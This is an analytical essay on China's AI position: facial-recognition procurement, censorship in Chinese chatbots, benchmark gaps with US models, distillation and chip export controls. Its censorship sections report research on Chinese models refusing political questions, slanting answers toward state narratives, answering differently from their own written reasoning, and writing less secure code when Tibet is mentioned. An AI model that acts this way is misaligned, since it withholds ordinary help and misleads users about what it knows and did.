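In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether the Chinese state's use of facial recognition against unrest also benefits the companies that make it. They used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had given to facial recognition companies. They then counted these companies' products using the industry ministry's records, since Chinese firms have to register new software and major upgrades there.

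When unrest broke out in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. This alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases. A booming city might have more protests and also more money to spend on technology. The researchers therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time and removed changes that affected all of China at once. In simplified form, they estimated β in this equation:

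purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect

A prefecture where unrest rose by one standard deviation bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition.

Something else could still have changed in a prefecture just as unrest broke out and led police to buy more facial recognition, so the study also used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a prefecture has unrest too. A thunderstorm itself gives police no reason to buy facial recognition. If they buy more after unrest that the weather helped to bring about, the unrest is probably the cause.

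A statistical program chose the best predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, which gave the researchers less freedom to pick ones that produced the result they wanted. The estimated effect was 0.35 to 0.38, but it depended partly on how the program randomly divided the data. The median over 100 divisions was 0.24, much closer to the original 0.20.

The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not either, so the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments buying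 more technology. Police forces that bought facial recognition also hired fewer people a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

To see how this affected the companies, Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first government contract. They called a contract politically motivated if a security agency issued it after a quarter of above-median unrest in its prefecture. Within two years, a company with such a contract had produced about 10 more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for governments. These companies had not been pulling ahead before the contract, which makes it less likely that the police had picked firms that were already about to do well.

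Police contracts also seemed to help companies more than contracts with other public bodies in the same places. In the simplest comparison, the difference was almost 10 products over two years. It fell to about four when the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, and one version of this smaller estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero. The researchers think the adjustment removes part of the real effect, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings.

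The chance that a company would start exporting roughly tripled, but from a very low level. Only 1 percent of companies with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. A police contract raised the chance by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points compared with a contract from another public body, in estimates that gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. The list of export deals started from a bibliography on governments' purchases of surveillance technology, so it is better evidence that foreign governments want Chinese surveillance products than that Chinese AI in general is competitive abroad.

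### How police data end up in commercial products

Police contracts can help companies with commercial work by giving them access to data. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use images like these to train a network that follows a person from one camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. Engineers have to divide their time between the police and commercial systems, but the company can use the same data, or the network it trained on them, for both.

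Private companies have few other ways to get so many images of faces. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared security agencies' contracts with one another to try to separate the value of the data from the money, prestige and political connections that a contract brings. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2 percent over their earlier output. They also produced 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent.

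The companies that won data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already produced more software, which is a reason for caution. But their output had not been rising faster before the contract, and adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. The result also held without Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be most valuable. Data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower prices, as one would expect if companies wanted the data as well as the fee.

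Handling so much video also taught companies to manage large datasets, and they wrote more software for storing and moving data. The commercial gains were about the same after the researchers accounted for how much of this software each company had written before its contract, which suggests that the data also helped directly, not only by giving companies this experience.

Governments can help companies in this way without repressing anyone. The same study notes that governments also hold large quantities of satellite images and health records, and cites a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon as an example. China's advantage came from collecting an enormous number of images of faces and letting companies work with them.

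### The limits of the facial recognition studies

The contracts in both studies date from 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT. The studies show that data from police cameras helped companies make other products that recognise people, but they do not show that such data helped anyone build a language model. They therefore do not refute Frey and Osborne's doubts about using surveillance data for quite different problems, although the police data was useful for a lot of commercial work.

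Counting registered software also measures new products, such as a system for counting pedestrians at a crossing, rather than breakthroughs. Beraja and colleagues describe most of what they counted as "micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions". They got similar results when they counted only new products and major upgrades, or only video recognition, which is harder than recognising faces in photographs. Chinese companies also held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial recognition accuracy, so the quality was high. But a country can excel at making such products and still rely on others for the field's most important ideas. The split between commercial and government products is also less certain than the total, because the program that sorted them by customer did so correctly only about 72 percent of the time.

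Some of the money and talent may have been diverted from other work. The researchers looked for this in three groups of companies that never won a government contract: those in places with unrest, those near the winners of police contracts, and the winners' sister companies. None of these groups seemed to suffer, and the sister companies even produced slightly more commercial software. However, all of these companies made facial recognition, and the researchers say they could not test whether the industry's growth held back other kinds of AI.

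*Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the data study, warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and crowd out resources. So China might have had better language models sooner if its police had bought fewer surveillance cameras. *AI-tocracy* claims only that repression contributes to China's AI innovation, not that it is the main source.

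### How Chinese language models censor

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations each for most models. The models dated from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

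Even when a model answered, the answer could be useless. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

These problems could come from the models' training text, since decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when asked in English. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, though its academic background might also explain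 why it was more open. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause but caution that their comparison can't prove it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a sharper comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by changing only the place in a request. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful show of support for the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could mobilise people.

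The models were less selective than the human censors, and also refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising. When tested, they could tell criticism from organising, so they were able to respond more selectively, but their developers had trained or restricted them not to.

Newer models may refuse less and slant their answers more. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can interpret images, including four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. With each generation, outright refusals tended to become rarer and answers promoting the government's view more common. Such an answer might call a detention camp in Xinjiang a "vocational training center". Two AI systems judged the answers, and matched the majority view of human experts on 89 percent of a sample. The Qwen models were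 small and differed in size and design, so the change may not be entirely due to how Alibaba handles politics.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but a lot of missing or slanted content. The model's final answers differed most noticeably from its written reasoning on politically sensitive subjects.

Slanted answers are worse for users than refusals, because a refusal at least tells them that something is missing. But they suit a developer who wants to satisfy the censors and still sell a useful product. They are also subtler than the blunter methods that Toner, Xiao and Ding described in 2023. A model that can discuss Xinjiang in the government's terms is still censored, but its developer no longer has to block every question about the region.

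Western models have these problems too. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia on questions about political figures. They found some refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of Chinese censorship in every model it covers. American developers also train on Chinese text, and Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data. The researchers did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. China's censorship therefore does some damage to its rivals' models as well as its own.

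### What censorship costs in ability

A model can censor political topics and still perform well on other tasks. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found heavy political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 but noted that the model performed about as well as leading reasoning models and beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Before R1 was released, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

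DeepSeek's R1 is strong evidence that a censored model can be powerful, but weaker evidence that censorship does not weaken a model, because R1 and o1 differ in many ways besides censorship. R1 might have been slightly better if DeepSeek's engineers had not had to think about politics. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same model, one with political training and one without.

Some of the best evidence that censorship makes Chinese AI worse comes from programming. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write software and checked the code for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the request had no political content. That rose to 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike told the model that it was working on an industrial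 control system in Tibet. Tibet has no obvious bearing on how to write secure code, so the increase looks like a side effect of something DeepSeek did in training or of the text the model learned from.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, according to The Hacker News (2025). The model sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused to write it. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model had the ability but did not use it. CrowdStrike suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese law and that this training had accidentally affected the code, but it did not establish the cause.

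The effect matters to a Tibetan organisation that uses R1, but we can infer little from it about China's position in AI, because hardly any programmers mention Tibet or Falun Gong in their requests. Lawfare points out that without such triggers, R1's rate of 19 percent was close to the 16 percent of a Western open model. Many things other than censorship could explain a difference of three percentage points.

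Censorship may be more noticeable in everyday use than in benchmark scores. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Products that companies build on Chinese models can also inherit the censorship, a concern people raised about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists. Censorship could be a good reason for a newspaper or a university history department to choose another model, but it matters much less to a factory that wants help with its machines.

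Censorship can also limit what a model learns. During an enforcement campaign in 2025, BaiChuan stopped using what regulators called questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. Removing a few political websites would do little harm to a model's general knowledge, but a cautious company might drop any foreign source that could contain forbidden material, including sources of good writing on science or economics. Mathematics benchmarks would be poor at detecting that loss.

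### Founders, researchers and travel bans

The argument about fear concerns people more than models. Tests of Chinese chatbots do not measure the loss of talented researchers who leave China or never return from abroad. The best-known cases offer mixed evidence. Many start-ups had based themselves overseas by 2023, but partly to avoid American restrictions. The Chinese government also barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta.

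A travel ban like the Manus one keeps skilled people in China for now. It also gives founders a good reason to start their next company elsewhere, since in China they may lose both the right to sell it and the right to leave. One case cannot show which effect is larger. The Manus ban followed an attempt to sell a Chinese-founded company to an American one, rather than a political offence, so it is evidence of the state guarding technology more than of censorship.

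*AI-tocracy* suggests that police demand might even make some entrepreneurs safer, because a government that relies on AI to stay in power has a reason to protect the property of the people who develop it. The paper does not test this, and Alibaba's AI business did not save Jack Ma from Beijing's anger in 2020. The idea seems more plausible for a company that runs the police's cameras than for a start-up whose chatbot might embarrass the government.

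Enough good researchers have stayed in China, or gone back, to keep its labs only months behind the American ones, so the most extreme version of the argument, that fear leaves China without the people it needs, is wrong. We can't tell from this how much better Chinese labs would be if nobody had left, or how many people avoid politically risky ideas. The gap of several months is not good evidence of a shortage of talent or freedom, because the Americans' much larger supply of compute could explain it by itself.

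### Why regulators did not shut strong models down

Chinese regulators have let hundreds of companies launch AI services, contrary to Eva_B's 2023 prediction that a powerful public chatbot would cause a political scandal and that the government would shut it down. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed the required filing, according to Pan and Xu. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

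These figures exclude companies that failed the tests or gave up, and they don't cover how long approval took or what it cost. Writing test questions and checking thousands of answers probably hurts a small start-up more than Alibaba, which can spread the expense over far more customers. Registration may therefore reduce competition even if it doesn't weaken the leading models. It is still much less restrictive than a ban, because hundreds of services can meet the requirement.

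Regulators also seem to prefer correcting companies to closing them. In the 2025 campaign, from April to July, they had companies improve their filters and training data. The internet company 360, for example, got better at blocking political and pornographic content. Officials can fine or shut down a company that does not comply, so they can tolerate some mistakes while it improves.

DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample to the prediction. Its model was strong enough to alarm American investors and still responded to almost two thirds of Pan and Xu's questions, though many of the answers were incomplete or wrong. The government did not shut it down. However, Pan and Xu accessed the models through developer APIs, and ordinary users may face more censorship. In Ernie Bot's public version, for instance, some questions make the whole conversation disappear.

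A more serious test would be a Chinese model that helped people organise a large protest. Beijing has long tolerated some criticism but is much less forgiving of collective action. A chatbot that occasionally answers honestly about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is embarrassing, but regulators can ask the company to fix it. They might well shut down a chatbot that helped thousands of people coordinate, however capable it was.

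## How large the American lead is and whether it can be kept

In July 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba released models that persuaded many people in Washington that the American lead had almost gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in late 2022, had seemingly shrunk to weeks. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.) Two months later Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported in The New York Times that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Chinese labs are very unlikely to have fallen five months further behind over one summer, and the estimates differ mainly because people measure different things.

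### Counting the months

Researchers usually measure the American lead by counting the months it takes a Chinese model to match an American one. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, putting it about eight months behind the frontier and level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek itself reported that V4 was about as good as American models that were only two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, also puts V4 only 2.2 months behind.

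The choice of tests explains much of this difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or even on the questions themselves, but can't prepare as closely for a private one. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores, whereas DeepSeek decided which scores to report. The eight-month estimate is therefore more believable than the two-month one.

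Most recent estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). A Mozilla report put it at four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put it at two to three months (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

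Epoch AI also found that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. They were 8 points behind on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier had been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. The first American model to pass a given level often passes it by several points, and the next may be much better again, so a short lag can go with a large difference in ability.

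### What a gap of 3 percent means

The lead looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. In April 2026 Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October China Daily reported that the research company Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The newspaper called this the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure from six months before was lower. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence must be measuring the gap differently, since their spring figures were so far apart.

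A small percentage can hide a lag of many months if the tests are too easy. These are some of CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best model:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
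| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Both models get almost everything right on the mathematics tests, so their similar scores there don't show that China has caught up. Researchers call such tests saturated, because a better model has no room to score higher. The gap is widest on the hacking test and on the two tests whose questions aren't public.

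CAISI combines the results using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a hard task 50 percent of the time, V4 should solve it about 7 percent of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves an easy task 99.9 percent of the time, V4 should solve it 98.6 percent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on a hard test and about 1 percentage point on an easy one.

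Stanford's percentage has a different weakness, which is that it depends on an arbitrary rating scale. It comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the best models score around 1,500. At that level, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model roughly 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The figure is a fair sign of how little difference people notice when they ask a chatbot ordinary questions, but a poor guide to which model is better at research or hacking.

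### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and unreleased models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the alarm of July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of coding on Arena. In Arena's general ranking, K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and was 40 percent cheaper. In the results Moonshot itself published, however, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests but Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

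A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to write attacks exploiting 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. K3 was stronger than any earlier open model, but it was far behind the American models in hacking.

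Moonshot followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one index, this model reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On another, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Moonshot also deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. The government testers used different tests, so these figures aren't comparable with theirs, but Moonshot had evidently improved very quickly in an area where it had been weak.

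In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba did not publish the weights. If other Chinese companies also keep their best models closed, comparisons based on open models will make China look weaker than it is.

Public comparisons also leave out stronger models that American labs have not released. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. OpenAI shelved a model in September because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after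 internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Holding back a model shrinks the measured gap without changing what the labs can do. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but they have more reason to release quickly because they need to win customers and attention. The American lead is therefore probably somewhat larger than public comparisons show.

The American lead in released models seems to be about six to nine months on difficult work such as hacking and large programming tasks, and more like two to four months on popular public tests.

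### What keeps the lead in place

The American advantages reinforce one another. Labs with more compute can build better models and earn more from them, and the revenue pays for more compute and attracts researchers. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and he says in Freedom Frequency that the gap is still widening. American labs get the newest chips, while Chinese labs have to rent or smuggle what they need.

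Chinese companies find it harder to turn good models into profits. They are winning customers abroad with low prices, but Alibaba's earnings fell in the quarter it reported in August 2026 as it spent heavily on AI, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). A company that gives away its model and undercuts its rivals has less money to develop the next model. American private investment is many times larger than China's, which widens the funding gap.

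However, more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10^24, roughly 120 times fewer, to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than either with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute. These compute figures cover only the training of the finished models. Labs also need chips to test ideas and serve customers, and Chinese labs are short of chips for those purposes too.

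### How rivals catch up

Following costs less than leading, because published research and successful products show rivals what works. Efficiency also improves for everyone. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall about sevenfold in nine months, so a lab with a seventh of its rival's compute could match the rival's present level in about that time. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate concerns the price of using models rather than the cost of training them. But it suggests why a lab with much less compute might trail by months rather than years, and why it could keep trailing for as long as the compute gap lasts.

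Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It lets a developer avoid much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. If those answers include the model's reasoning, the developer can train on that too.

Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect the gap to be bigger without distillation. Some users found that an early DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but the internet contains so much text from ChatGPT that the model could have learned the response there. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder argues that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. Distillation could explain those results if American companies had blocked answers about hacking, leaving Moonshot with few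 to copy. But Moonshot might have given hacking a low priority, and the accusation remains unproved.

Distillation can help a follower stay close but is unlikely to put it in front, because distillation requires a better model to copy. If the United States could stop it entirely, the American lead would probably grow, though nobody has measured by how much. Stealing a model's weights could do more damage, since the thief would get all the model's abilities at once.

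Open-weight models threaten the commercial side of the lead, because American labs can charge a large premium only for what their models do better. Over a 30-day period ending in early October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, according to China Daily. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, and its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

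China has other strengths that matter over a longer period. It can build power stations quickly and has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Its manufacturers could also put AI into robots and other products on a huge scale. Wang used to think these strengths would let China win in the long run. He changed his mind over the past year, mostly because of the widening compute gap, company leaders' fear of Beijing and China's weak economy. His earlier view could still prove right if China solved its chip problem.

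### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Washington's main tool for keeping the lead has been to limit China's access to chips. It has changed course several times:

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.
- **October 2023.** Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls.
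- **December 2024.** The Bureau of Industry and Security added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
- **January 2025.** In its last days, the Biden administration issued Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework.
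- **December 2025.** Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best.
- **November 2026.** The administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

The government published the conditions of the H200 decision in the Federal Register in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American users, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. According to a think tank report that Ostrovsky cites, the rule could still have given China 890,000 H200s, more than twice the number of AI chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the report, said that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor".

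Chinese customs officials then blocked the chips, at least at first. Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that Beijing had good reasons to look as if it was refusing them. It wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and Washington to think that China didn't need American ones.

The November 2026 rule deals with a gap in the earlier ones, which let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent time on them in places like Malaysia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

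An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computing a group of chips can do. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a lab needs to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips between buildings. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving them.

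The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts many deals with American companies there. The government says in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Officials will have to find out who is using a rented chip, which is harder than checking physical shipments.

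### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have said the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" but that the bans on chips were. Egan also called limited access to chips the primary constraint on China's AI progress.

The lag between Chinese and American models fell from years to months while the export controls were in force. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies had barely begun to build rivals to ChatGPT in late 2022 and so had a lot of easy catching up to do. Distillation and rented chips also helped them. The controls directly restrict compute, where the American lead has grown. They probably affected how many experiments Chinese labs could run and how many customers they could serve more than how good their best models were.

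The controls also gave Chinese labs a reason to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic companies. These companies have since taken a much larger share of the Chinese market, but that could be simply because the controls kept Nvidia's chips out. Their production is still small. A forecast that Ostrovsky cites implies that China will make fewer than 445,000 AI chips in 2026. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones.

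Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its blocking of H200s suggests it would now favour domestic chips even if Washington dropped the controls. That weakens the argument for selling American chips to keep China dependent on them, because this works only if China is willing to buy.

Export controls on chips create customers for Chinese chipmakers, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for those companies to supply them. The controls could slow China for many years if the equipment limits hold, but if China learns to make the machines, the controls will have helped create a strong competitor.

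### A supply chain that no country owns

The United States can't make frontier AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources from California. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

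The United States can control many foreign-made products because they contain or depend on American technology. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with that technology, and it used such rules in December 2024 to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. But the controls work much better when other governments cooperate. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea stopped cooperating, the American lead in compute would be at serious risk.

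China also has leverage over the supply chain because it processes about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, motors and precision equipment. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules that would have covered some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rules for a year when Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. Other countries have rare earth deposits, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

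The American lead is most vulnerable in Taiwan, where a war or a Chinese blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. China would suffer too, but it already works with fewer of these chips, so AI development might be set back more in the United States. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but not nearly enough to replace the output of its factories in Taiwan.

### Forecasts for 2030

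In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the United States and China would jointly lead AI by 2030 and that neither was likely to dominate overall. It expects China to lead in 8 of 17 important industries by then, including large language models, according to *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Chinese companies are behind in most of the hardware AI needs, from chips to optical networking. The analysts expect them to become competitive, but don't expect China to be fully self-sufficient in chips.

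The same analysts think American models may keep a slim edge at the frontier. Their prediction that China will also lead in language models depends on counting low cost and wide use as part of leading. They expect China's skill at making software efficient to help it most with cheap AI.

凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026) interpreted Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast more triumphantly than Bloomberg Intelligence did, concluding that a blockade can keep China out of markets but can't hold back its abilities. Bloomberg Intelligence said that trade disputes are more likely to change where Chinese companies expand than to stop them. It also warned that Chinese AI companies wouldn't make profits until their price war eased.

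The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged in May 2025 that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in a lasting way by 2030. It compared funding, regulation, talent, models, compute and the spread of AI, and found that China trailed or had no clear lead. China could still draw level without surpassing the United States for good, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

Since 2023, Chinese models have stayed between 4 and 14 months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index, despite new export controls, DeepSeek's success and enormous American spending. The safest forecast may be that the lag stays in that range. A breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking or a war over Taiwan could change that, as could AI that speeds up its own development so much that compute matters more than ever.

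### What a lead of some months is worth

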